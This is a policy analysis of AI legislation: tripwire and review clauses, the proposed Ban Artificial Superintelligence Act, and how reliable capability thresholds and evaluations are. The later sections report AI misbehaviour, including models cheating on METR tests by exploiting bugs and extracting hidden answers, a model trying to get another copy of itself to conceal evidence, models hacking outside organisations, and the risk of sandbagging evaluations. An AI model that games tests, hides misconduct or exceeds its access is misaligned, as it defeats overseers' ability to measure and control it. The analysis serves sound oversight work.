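A trigger based on the share of research that is automated would fit a review better than a fixed restriction. If AI systems did half of a company's research without human review, people might be losing control of the process, or the company might only have bought better tools. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises tying security policy to demonstrations of capability and labour policy to observed effects on jobs and wages. A rising share of automated research could matter for both, so officials would first have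 to work out what it meant. PolicyRisk's online bill tracker lists the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* as H.R. 10180 with the status "introduced", so it too lapses in January unless Congress passes it first.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a 360-day deadline for its plan for permanent oversight. According to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, the plan must summarise what the tests found, including any scheming (the hidden pursuit of a system's own aims), and match its proposed rules to those risks. The Secretary must report, and the content is open. But the deadline does not depend on test results, so an alarming result on day 20 would not bring the plan forward.

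### Preparing a state without a date

Officials who must decide within a month also need responses they can carry out. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* starts with the UK's preparations for an influenza pandemic, which topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Those preparations did not account for people spreading disease without symptoms, so they worked poorly against Covid-19. The paper proposes that governments stop trying to rank AI disasters by likelihood and instead identify the abilities they would need across many different disasters.

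The method pairs each of 28 invented crises with 65 abilities a government might need, such as cutting off a model's access to computing power. For each pair, raters judge whether the ability would help, whether the government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. In a pilot, the research team rated 13 of the 65 abilities and found that a government would have to prepare all but one of them in advance. Some scenarios in which people lost control of an AI system needed 12 of the 13 at once. At most two team members rated each case, and the study treats the numbers as illustrations. They do suggest that a recipient of reports may need many abilities for responding to them, prepared in advance.

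The study recommends naming in advance which institution leads in each kind of crisis and checking which contacts with companies and allied regulators already work. Both steps would require few resources. It also wants governments to revisit their scenarios at agreed signposts, but it does not say when they should act, which it acknowledges as a limit. An automatic review would prompt the official to decide whether to act, and this kind of planning would provide options to choose from.

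*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, whose author also led the capability study, proposes that a public authority keep a registry of scenarios. Before any crisis, developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each submit the threshold at which they would act, what they would do and the resources they had set aside. Some would post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their threshold was reached. Combined with a review, the registry would let the public compare an official's decision with the plan her agency had filed.

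The same paper cites the International Health Regulations as a model of compulsory escalation with deadlines. Under those rules, a country must assess an urgent outbreak within 48 hours and notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that it may be an international emergency. The rules provide questions to guide the assessment but leave the judgement to the country's experts.

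### An example clause

The clause below is invented. It builds on the example of the developer that reports the highest cyber-risk level on 1 March 2027 and plans to release its model on 1 April.

1. A developer shall notify the agency within 24 hours of finding that a frontier model has reached the highest cyber-risk level in its safety framework, or that its tests cannot rule this out. If government testers make the same finding, they shall notify the agency themselves.
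2. Within 30 days of the notice, the director shall decide whether to leave the model alone, order more tests, or restrict the model under a power that she already holds. The developer shall not release the model outside the company until she publishes her decision or the 30 days end.
3. The director shall publish her decision and her reasons on the day she decides. The reasons shall set out the evidence on both sides and name the findings that would reopen the question. She may withhold technical details that would help an attacker, but shall give them to the responsible committees of the legislature.
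4. If the director has published no decision after 30 days, the developer shall wait until she publishes one, but for no more than another 30 days. She shall explain the delay to the committees in person within a week.
5. This section expires three years after it takes effect unless the legislature renews it. Six months earlier, the agency shall publish a list of all its reviews, their results and what later happened with each model.

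The director receives the notice on 1 March and must decide by 31 March. If she decides not to intervene, the developer releases the model on 1 April as planned. If she publishes nothing, she must appear before the committees by 7 April, and the developer must delay the release until 30 April at the latest.

The developer could avoid making the finding that starts the review, so the government's testers can also start it. The phrase "cannot rule this out" works like Karnofsky's buffer.

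The wait in the second paragraph is a short automatic restriction. Without it, a developer could notify the agency and sell the model the next day. Similarly, under American merger law, companies planning a large merger generally have to wait 30 days after notifying the government.

The fourth paragraph, on missed deadlines, was the hardest to draft. If a missed deadline allowed the release, a company would gain by slowing the review. If it banned the model until the agency acted, a vacancy at the agency could keep a harmless model off the market for years. The clause therefore delays the release for a limited time and makes the director answer for the delay. Saying only that the agency "shall" act would be too weak, since presidents have ignored their duty to respond to Medicare funding warnings.

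Courts can help a little. The US Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that where a law sets a deadline but leaves the manner of acting to an agency, a judge can order the agency to act but cannot tell it what to do. That makes a review easier to enforce than a discretionary power. But a lawsuit would probably take longer than the 60 days in the clause, so the threat of one matters mainly to an agency that habitually misses deadlines.

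The expiry date also has a drawback. The Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have ended most of its major provisions after three years, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubted whether so large a system could last under that limit. A single review clause is much simpler. Its expiry would force legislators to look at the agency's list and ask whether the reviews had ever changed anything, but it would also let a hostile majority end the reviews by doing nothing.

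### What a review changes

The director in the clause cannot shelve the notice without responding. If she allows the release and the model later helps thieves break into a bank, the public will be able to read what she knew on 31 March and why she thought the release was acceptable. Because she has to explain her decision whether or not she acts, doing nothing loses part of the advantage it has under the discretionary bills.

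False alarms also do less harm under the clause. Suppose an agency receives ten notices a year and nine concern harmless models. Under a statute that kept each model off the market for 90 days, those nine developers would lose a total of 810 days of sales. If the director met her deadlines, they would lose at most 270 days under the clause, and none if they notified her at least 30 days before their planned releases. She would still spend staff time on nine unnecessary reviews.

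Triggering a review by mistake does less harm than triggering a ban by mistake, so the threshold can be lower. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* warns that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block coordinated action. A company has less reason to dispute the threshold if crossing it leads to a month of questions than if it leads to a ban. It would still have some reason, since a review could end in a ban and might frighten customers even if it did not.

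### Paperwork, staff and speed

Critics expect such reviews to become routine. A director who has cleared ten models may clear the eleventh by copying the same paragraph. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* describes how indicators that nobody pays to maintain similarly decay into "periodic check-ins" that give no early warning. The clause is meant to prevent this by requiring the director to name the findings that would reopen each case, so that a later official can check whether they have appeared. The final list would also expose a run of identical decisions. These measures make it easier to notice an empty review, but they can't make a director think hard about the evidence. Some reviews would probably still be a formality, as some decisions are under any system.

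The shortage of staff is a harder problem, since governments have few people who can judge a frontier model in 30 days. Defenders answer that an official would need the same experts to use a discretionary power well, and that a missed deadline at least makes the shortage public. The workload should also be small at first, because few frontier models will reach a company's highest level. A legislature could charge large developers for the reviews, as New York and Illinois do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that it is much better to build the means to evaluate models too early than to meet a dangerous capability unprepared. Better tools might also help. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead a consortium with industry to build verification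 technology. But if a legislature sets the deadline without funding the reviews, directors will probably approve nearly everything on day 30.

Delay may be the most serious objection, because a developer can improve a model several times while an agency reviews the first version. Flood planners also need time to act, so they watch for early signs. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), a study of flooding in New Zealand, separates the signal, which warns that a decision is approaching, from the trigger, which starts the change before flooding causes harm.

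Suppose that an AI model becomes dangerous at a test score of 100, that scores rise steadily by 10 points a month, and that a review takes one month and putting safeguards in place takes another two. The review must then begin at a score of 70. If scores rise by 20 points a month, it must begin at 40. Many of the models reviewed at that score will be harmless, so it is important that a false alarm does little damage.

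Some policies already include early warning signals. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI with "yellow lines" and "red lines". Approaching a yellow line calls for more protection and oversight before work continues, while crossing a red line can lead to limits on development or release. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers also estimate when they might pass their highest risk tier. A legislature could let such an estimate trigger the review, so that the director would begin work before the model was finished.

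Progress isn't always steady, however, and a new ability can appear between one test and the next. The clause also lets the developer use the model inside the company during the 30 days, and an agent running there could break into other companies' systems. If a model has already escaped or someone has stolen its weights, a month is far too long to deliberate. Defenders of reviews therefore also need an emergency power that an official could use on the first day, such as the provisional orders in the FRONTIER Act. That power would be discretionary, so in the fastest and most dangerous cases the public would still depend on an official's willingness to use it.

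## The case against waiting for a threshold

Tripwire statutes, discretionary powers and automatic reviews all let developers continue until certain evidence appears. Some lawmakers, researchers and AI company employees think there is already enough evidence, and that governments should restrict the most powerful systems now and relax the restrictions later.

Part of their case is that a threshold may leave too little time to respond. In the earlier example, a model became dangerous at a score of 100, scores rose by 10 points a month, and the review and safeguards took three months, so the review had to begin at 70. If progress doubled in speed on the day the review opened, the model would reach 100 after six weeks, with the review finished but only a quarter of the safeguards built. At 35 points a month, the review would have to begin at a score below zero, so a conditional rule that left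 enough time would restrict every model from the start.

A doubling in the pace of AI progress is plausible. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the ban.

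### Conditions that came true

Some advocates of a pause propose "retroactive" if-then commitments, based on the conditions a careful person would have written down in 2020. One condition would surely have been a model that deceives people or pretends to share its developers' aims. Researchers have since caught models doing both in experiments, but no industry-wide pause followed. Under the proposal, developers would act as if they had made these commitments and pause until, at a minimum, safety researchers agreed on the right safeguards and the developers had fully implemented them. A model that came close to a condition without clearly meeting it would also trigger a pause, because the advocates want to stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof.

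The reasoning resembles the economists' flood-plain example. People make better rules before they have built houses on the land or invested billions of dollars in a model. If deception no longer alarms developers because they have grown used to it and have products to sell, they should follow the judgement they would have made earlier.

But people may also have changed their minds for good reasons. Someone who feared deceptive models in 2020 may have pictured one far more capable than those that later lied in experiments. Hindsight is also a problem. Nobody wrote these commitments, so an advocate in 2026 can choose conditions she knows have come true and forget the ones that have not.

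Actual promises are better evidence. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Senator Sanders's office cited statements in which major AI companies said they would pause if their technology became difficult to operate safely or outran their safeguards. The office then listed incidents from that summer in which OpenAI's models had reached four other services besides Hugging Face, Anthropic's had broken into three organisations, and one of Meta's had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. It concluded that no company had taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. Because the promises are worded so loosely, each company can judge for itself whether it has to pause, and could answer that it had repaired the tests and that its technology was still safe to operate.

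An open letter from 2023 had a clearer condition. More than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, asked AI companies to pause for at least six months and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* from Sanders' Senate office. The companies did not pause, so the condition was met within months, but the letter was not binding and governments did not step in.

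### Did work on tests crowd out the argument for restraint?

Some of the same critics complain that much of the AI safety field's talent and money in 2024 and 2025 went into designing capability tests and persuading companies to adopt safety frameworks. They think people worried about AI could instead have told legislators directly that nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at most intellectual work. The critics believe that legislators who study the danger seriously tend to agree, and can then choose among familiar tools such as liability for harm, limits on data centres and taxes on chips. They also say that nobody has worked out how governments would use a test result to make a decision.

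Defenders of if-then commitments reply that people were interested in tests before these commitments existed, and that tests have other uses. They add that campaigns to slow AI down have not produced a law either. Some think a pause in 2023 would have been a mistake, because it would have kept researchers from learning from more capable models while preventing almost no catastrophic risk.

The laws described earlier partly support each side. California made companies' safety frameworks enforceable, so the work on company policies did shape legislation, but no state law lets an official halt a dangerous model. No one can know whether direct argument would have achieved more, and claims about how much effort went into the tests are personal guesses. A proposal for an outright ban reached Congress after a summer of alarming incidents, which probably helped it more than any change in the advocates'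 strategy.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Representative Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that the Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee and the House bill to the Oversight Committee.

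The bill combines a temporary pause, a permanent ban and a licensing system under a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

| Part | What it covers | What it forbids | What lifts the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure the department's secretary would adjust every year | Training, modifying or fine-tuning them, and releasing any not yet released | The department is fully staffed and has issued its safety rules |
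| Licensing, after the pause | Advanced systems | Deploying them without the department's approval | Approval of the particular system |
| Ban on precursors | Systems with any of six listed traits | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying them, even inside a company | Nothing, as long as the system has the trait |
| Ban on superintelligence | Systems that surpass humans in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity | Developing or deploying them | Nothing |

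The bill calls these traits "superintelligence precursor characteristics". They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the capacities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

A person who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that would dissolve it and cancel its charter, and the government could seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. According to Tom's Guide, the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous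 system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

### Restriction as the default

Crossing a threshold normally imposes a restriction, and under the other proposals a developer may proceed until a report or a finding stops it. The pause in this bill instead bars developers from proceeding until the government has built a department and written rules.

If the bill had taken effect on 1 January 2027 and the invented developer's model was above 10^25 operations, the release planned for 1 April would be unlawful whatever the tests showed. If the department was ready in September, the developer could apply for approval then. Under the bill, the agency director who files a report and does nothing would be preventing the release instead of allowing it.

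A pause changes what companies want from the government. A developer facing a review gains from a slow or understaffed agency if the deadline passes without a decision. Under a pause, the developer needs a working department and finished rules, and would have reason to lobby for both. An earlier Sanders bill, which the U.S. Senate (2026) sent to the same committee in March, would have used similar leverage by stopping the construction of new data centres until Congress enacted a law protecting the public from AI.

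"Fully staffed" is also a weak milestone because government departments always have vacancies. Members of Congress who wanted to end AI development could underfund the department to prolong the pause, while a president who opposed the restrictions could quickly fill it with friends of the industry and approve weak rules. The Department of Homeland Security opened in March 2003, just over three months after Congress created it, but Congress assembled it from existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies whose work it had just stopped.

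During the pause, officials could keep a dangerous model off the market without any test results, but the ban on precursors would depend on them. According to Reason, one of the listed traits is breaking past restrictions to hack into computers, so a developer that reported its highest cyber-risk level would probably be admitting that it had an illegal system. The threat of prison and dissolution gives developers a very strong reason not to run the test. The sponsors respond that the department itself would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. That would require government testers with deep access to every large developer.

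### How much the bill would catch

CSIS's count from May 2026 implies that about 18 models had used more than 10^25 operations. In the EU, the developer of a harmless model that crosses that line has to do some extra work. This bill would freeze the model, which makes the known weaknesses of compute as a measure much more serious. If the ban on modifying covered systems had no exception for repairs, it would also stop a developer from correcting a safety flaw in a model already in use.

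Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI, and he told reporters he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Many specialised medical models use far less compute than 10^25 operations. Systems already on sale could apparently stay on sale, since the pause blocks only new releases.

The precursor list is harder to defend as narrow. The sponsors' press release, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes existing models as able to hack into computers and automate research that builds smarter AI. Reason infers that the bill would outlaw the systems that frontier companies develop today, and adds that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The inference looks right if the sponsors' description is accurate. They might accept it, because Casar said the bill would "immediately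 halt" the capacity of AI to develop new AI in place of humans. But the bill would then ban existing systems as well as hypothetical future ones, and people who support it for its title should know that.

### What counts as superintelligence

The sponsors changed their definition within three weeks. The summary from early September covered systems that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to match humans at most tasks. The summary's definition might therefore have banned a product that had just gone on sale. The version introduced later that month covers only systems that exceed humans across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering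 humanity.

The narrower wording is better but still hard to apply. A court would have to decide which domains count and which humans set the standard. No tester can safely check whether a system could destroy humanity, so officials would have to rely on indirect signs, as Karnofsky did with weapons. The precursor list supplies those signs, and it is easier to apply than the definition because it describes things models can already do. To exempt existing models, drafters would have to say how much automation of research is too much. Reason notes that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems.

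### If other countries continue

An American pause would not stop work in China. Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Amodei both said early in 2026 that they would support a pause or slowdown if other countries joined. These are also if-then commitments, and no country will pause if each waits for the others.

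The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad, but the American pause would not wait for them. In an Associated Press interview reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Sanders defended the prospect of an agreement by pointing out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The example is good evidence that rivals can agree, but it gives little support for stopping first, because the treaty they signed in 1987 bound both countries together and let each inspect the other's sites.

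The risk of stopping first depends on the size of the lead and the length of the pause. President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, the country could pause for a few months with less risk than his opposition suggests. A pause that lasted several years because a department was understaffed would be riskier.

### The politics

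The bill had little chance in 2026. Republicans controlled Congress, and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump said of superintelligence that the government would "encourage it, not rein it in". His Executive Order 14409 also rules out compulsory licensing of new models. Even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these dangers, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, however, publicly endorsed the bill.

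Both versions will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress acts. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original co-sponsor, wants Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda on the first day of the new Congress. By Lau and colleagues' seat count, overriding a veto could take votes from 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, even if every Democrat voted for the bill.

Supporters can fairly reply that Congress has not passed the milder bills either. A proposal can also influence a narrower law without passing. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar suggested a narrower version of this one, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement that he thought might attract some Republicans.

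### Common ground with supporters of fixed responses

A skinny bill would bring Casar close to the people who want if-then rules. Karnofsky's tripwires include automating AI research and help with weapons and hacking, and the bill lists all three as precursors. Amodei's suggested wait of 60 to 90 days also concerns automating AI research. Both camps distrust an official who has to decide when a model is finished and customers are waiting, and they want the legislature to decide beforehand. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, who popularised automatic triggers, wanted governments to have much the same powers as the new department.

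The two sides still disagree about who must act while the evidence is unclear. Supporters of tripwires would let a developer continue until tests showed that a model was near a dangerous capability, while supporters of a default restriction would make it stop until the government was ready to judge. The two positions move closer if tripwire supporters widen their buffers or if supporters of a restriction accept an end date. Both policies would need the same testers, because a department that approves models and a regulator that enforces a tripwire must each find out what a model can do.

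## How reliable a reported threshold must be

Enforcing a tripwire, a review or a licence depends on measurements of what a model can do, and measurements of frontier models are often wrong. A rule based on a poor measurement may still be better than leaving the decision to an official, depending largely on how much harm a mistaken response would do and what the official would have done.

### A small model of the choice

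The following model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. A developer reports that a frontier model has crossed a response threshold, and the government has either a binding rule or a discretionary power for dealing with the report. The comparison needs six quantities:

- *q* is the chance that a model over the line is dangerous.
- *H* is the net benefit of responding if it is.
- *C* is the cost of responding if it is not.
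- *a* is the chance that an official who is free to choose responds to a dangerous model.
- *b* is the chance that she responds to a harmless one.
- *k* is the chance that the government carries out a binding rule when its condition is met.

For each report, the average value of the two arrangements is:

Rule: k[qH − (1 − q)C]

Discretion: aqH − b(1 − q)C

Suppose q is 0.2, H is $100 billion, C is $5 billion, and the government always carries out the rule (k = 1). The rule gains 0.2 × 100 = $20 billion on dangerous models and loses 0.8 × 5 = $4 billion on harmless ones, for a net gain of $16 billion. An official who responds to 60 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the harmless ones gains $12 billion and loses $0.4 billion, for a net gain of $11.6 billion. The rule is worth more even though four out of five responses are mistakes, because missing a dangerous model costs twenty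 times as much as stopping a harmless one.

| What changes | Rule | Discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (q = 0.2, H = 100, C = 5, a = 0.6, b = 0.1, k = 1) | 16 | 11.6 |
| q falls to 0.05 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| k falls to 0.6 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| a rises to 0.9 | 16 | 17.6 |
| C rises to 20 | 4 | 10.4 |

With the other numbers unchanged, the rule loses its advantage if q falls below about 0.10, if k falls below about 0.73, or if a rises above 0.82. The limit on q comes from comparing the two formulas. When k is 1, the rule is better if (1 − a)qH is greater than (1 − b)(1 − q)C. The left side is the benefit of stopping dangerous models that the official would have let through, and the right side is the cost of stopping harmless models that she would have allowed. Here 40q must exceed 4.5(1 − q), so q must exceed 4.5/44.5, or about 0.10.

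The model leaves out how a rule changes what developers do beforehand, such as building the $2 billion of protection in the earlier example, so it understates the case for rules. It also leaves out dangerous AI models that never cross the threshold. The rule does nothing about those, but an official with discretionary power might act on them.

Only the past conduct of officials and governments can supply values for a, b and k. The value of q depends on the measurements.

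### How good a test has to be

The chance q depends on how many of the tested models are dangerous, as well as on the accuracy of the test. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test puts 45 of them over the line, along with 285 (30 per cent) of the 950 harmless models. Of the 330 models over the line, 45 are dangerous, so q is about 0.14. Even with this crude test, the rule is worth more than discretion, and it would remain so until the test put about 42 per cent of the harmless models over the line.

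A more burdensome response requires a more reliable test. If C is 20, perhaps because the law imposes a long ban instead of a short delay, the rule is better only if the test puts no more than roughly 10 per cent of the harmless models over the threshold. A legislature can therefore base a 30-day wait on a crude test but needs a far better test for a shutdown.

Nobody can put actual numbers into this calculation yet, because experts have no agreed set of dangerous models to try a test on. But they can check whether a test gives the same result when it is repeated.

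### One model with three time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Suppose a statute restricted any model with a time horizon above 24 hours.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and produced three figures, because the model cheated often and the result depended on how METR scored those attempts. The model exploited bugs in the test software or used methods that the tasks did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

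| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval | Over 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given | Yes |

The same model would be both under the line and over it. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement.

The drafters could write METR's standard method into the statute, but they would then have to decide how to treat the interval, since GPT-5.6 Sol's runs from 5 to 40 hours and the threshold is 24. If the lower end counted, GPT-5.6 Sol would not be restricted. Developers would also gain from poor tests, because using fewer tasks widens the interval and lowers its bottom end. If the upper end counted, the model would cross the threshold, and its developer would have a reason to pay for a more precise test.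 More harmless models would also cross it, which would lower q, so counting the upper end suits a review or a short delay better than a ban.

METR had no reliable number, but it still concluded from OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This favours a review, in which a person can weigh several kinds of evidence, over a restriction that depends on one figure. But some of METR's evidence came from the company whose model it was evaluating.

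Besides cheating, errors in task lengths can distort a model's measured horizon. METR estimates the length of each task from the times of people who completed it, and treats that length as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous forum analysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allows for mistakes in those times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a horizon of 11.3 hours, that gives a range of about 5 to 26 hours, which again includes the threshold. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so a trigger based on how fast models improve might be more reliable than one based on how good they are.

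The same proportional increase in time horizon also does not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the figures for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The distortion lies between about 2 and 30 minutes, far below the invented trigger, but a forecast of when models will reach 24 hours could still be wrong if it relied on progress in that range.

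A model's time horizon on tests may overstate how long a job it can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares test results with data from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside those companies, and finds that the models manage much shorter tasks there. He suspects that tests favour tidy tasks whose answers a computer can check. That would make some reported threshold crossings false alarms. Hacking may be an exception, because an attacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked.

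METR has been adding less tidy tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes one new task that asked models to design tests for METR's own researchers, who found none of the results useful. A model may therefore far exceed a threshold based on coding tasks and still lack the judgement to run a research project.

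### Scores that depend on the settings

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9 per cent with one that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

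Astra would exceed a statutory threshold of 80 per cent with one harness but not with the other. With the standard harness, its score also depended on how much reasoning testers allowed, ranging from 17.5 per cent on the low setting to 62.7 per cent on the maximum. It scored 35.2 per cent with no reasoning, which was higher than on low. With the other harness, it scored at least 96.7 per cent on every setting.

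ARC Prize publishes both results because they have different uses. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms. A regulator who worries about misuse should care more about the higher score, because a capable user will choose the settings that work best. The higher score also cost less to get, at about $19,000 against $26,000. The games do not measure danger, but tests of hacking ability also run through a harness, so their scores could depend on the harness in the same way.

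The drafters could require tests with the strongest known settings, but somebody has to look for those settings, and a company's willingness to look depends on what it stands to gain. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 scores and investigated. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the result, which made the company look better. If a high score had kept the model off the market, OpenAI would have had good reason to accept the low one.

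### Compute as a stand-in

Training compute is easier to count than capability, but the same amount of compute now produces a much more capable model than it did a year ago. A November finding by METR suggests that this change has sped up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

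In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats a model's capability, or "effective compute", as its training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If training compute triples every year and better methods contribute another factor of three, effective compute grows ninefold a year. Researchers measure this growth on a logarithmic scale, so doubling its pace means growing 81-fold a year. If training compute still only triples, better methods must contribute the remaining factor of 27.

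To keep covering equally capable models, a legislature would then have to lower its threshold from 10^26 to about 3.7 × 10^24 operations within a year. The growth rates in this example are invented, but they fit Cotra's estimate that methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.

The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It covers one company, uses that company's own version of a public index, and depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone one could argue for a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no lasting change of pace. A government that saw only released models might therefore miss the acceleration.

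q also falls as more harmless models cross a fixed threshold. If 200 models passed 10^26 operations by 2030, roughly as Epoch AI expects, and ten of them were dangerous, q would be 0.05, half the minimum for the rule in the illustrative model. That would be too low for a ban but not for a coverage threshold.

### Findings that are neither yes nor no

A statute tied to a threshold needs a date on which a model crossed it. In the autumn of 2026, informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety framework, the one for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects improvement in its models at twice the rate of the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

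METR's estimate of 1.9 does not settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold, because its interval extends above and below 2, and METR's comparison period may not be the policy's. In early November Anthropic said in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the confidential evidence, thinks the company had already met it.

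METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a law had given officials 30 days from the crossing to decide, they would not have known whether that period had started in July, in November, or not at all.

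Companies can also report that they "cannot rule out" a capability. The invented review clause counts such a report as crossing the threshold, but the phrase can mean that a model nearly passed a hard test, or only that the company ran out of hard tests.

Suppose an agency receives ten such reports. In three of them the model nearly passed, and the chance of danger is 0.4. In the other seven the tests were too easy to show anything, and the chance is 0.05. The average is about 0.16, which in the illustrative model is enough to justify a binding response to all ten. An agency that could tell the groups apart would restrict the first three models and only review the other seven. A law should therefore require the developer to state which tests it ran, how the model did and why it remains unsure.

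Company policies seldom provide that much detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because their thresholds used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. The scores apply to the documents, not to what the companies do, and nuclear power is a demanding comparison for such a young industry. But the wording matters because California can now fine a developer for breaking its own framework, and a court cannot easily find that a developer broke a promise to act on "severe" risk.

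Even a clear finding may rest on weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected in particular to a staff survey's small sample and question framing. This suggests that an agency would miss such weaknesses if it received only the company's conclusion.

### Models that recognise a test

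METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A model that can recognise a test could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but neither observation shows that GPT-5.6 Sol hid an ability from METR.

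Sandbagging would weaken a binding rule in two ways. Suppose that 20 of the 45 dangerous models that crossed the line in the earlier example had instead underperformed on purpose and stayed below it. The line would catch 25 dangerous models and the same 285 harmless ones, so q would fall from 0.14 to 0.08. The rule would be worth less than discretion even for the models it caught, and it would do nothing about the 20 it missed.

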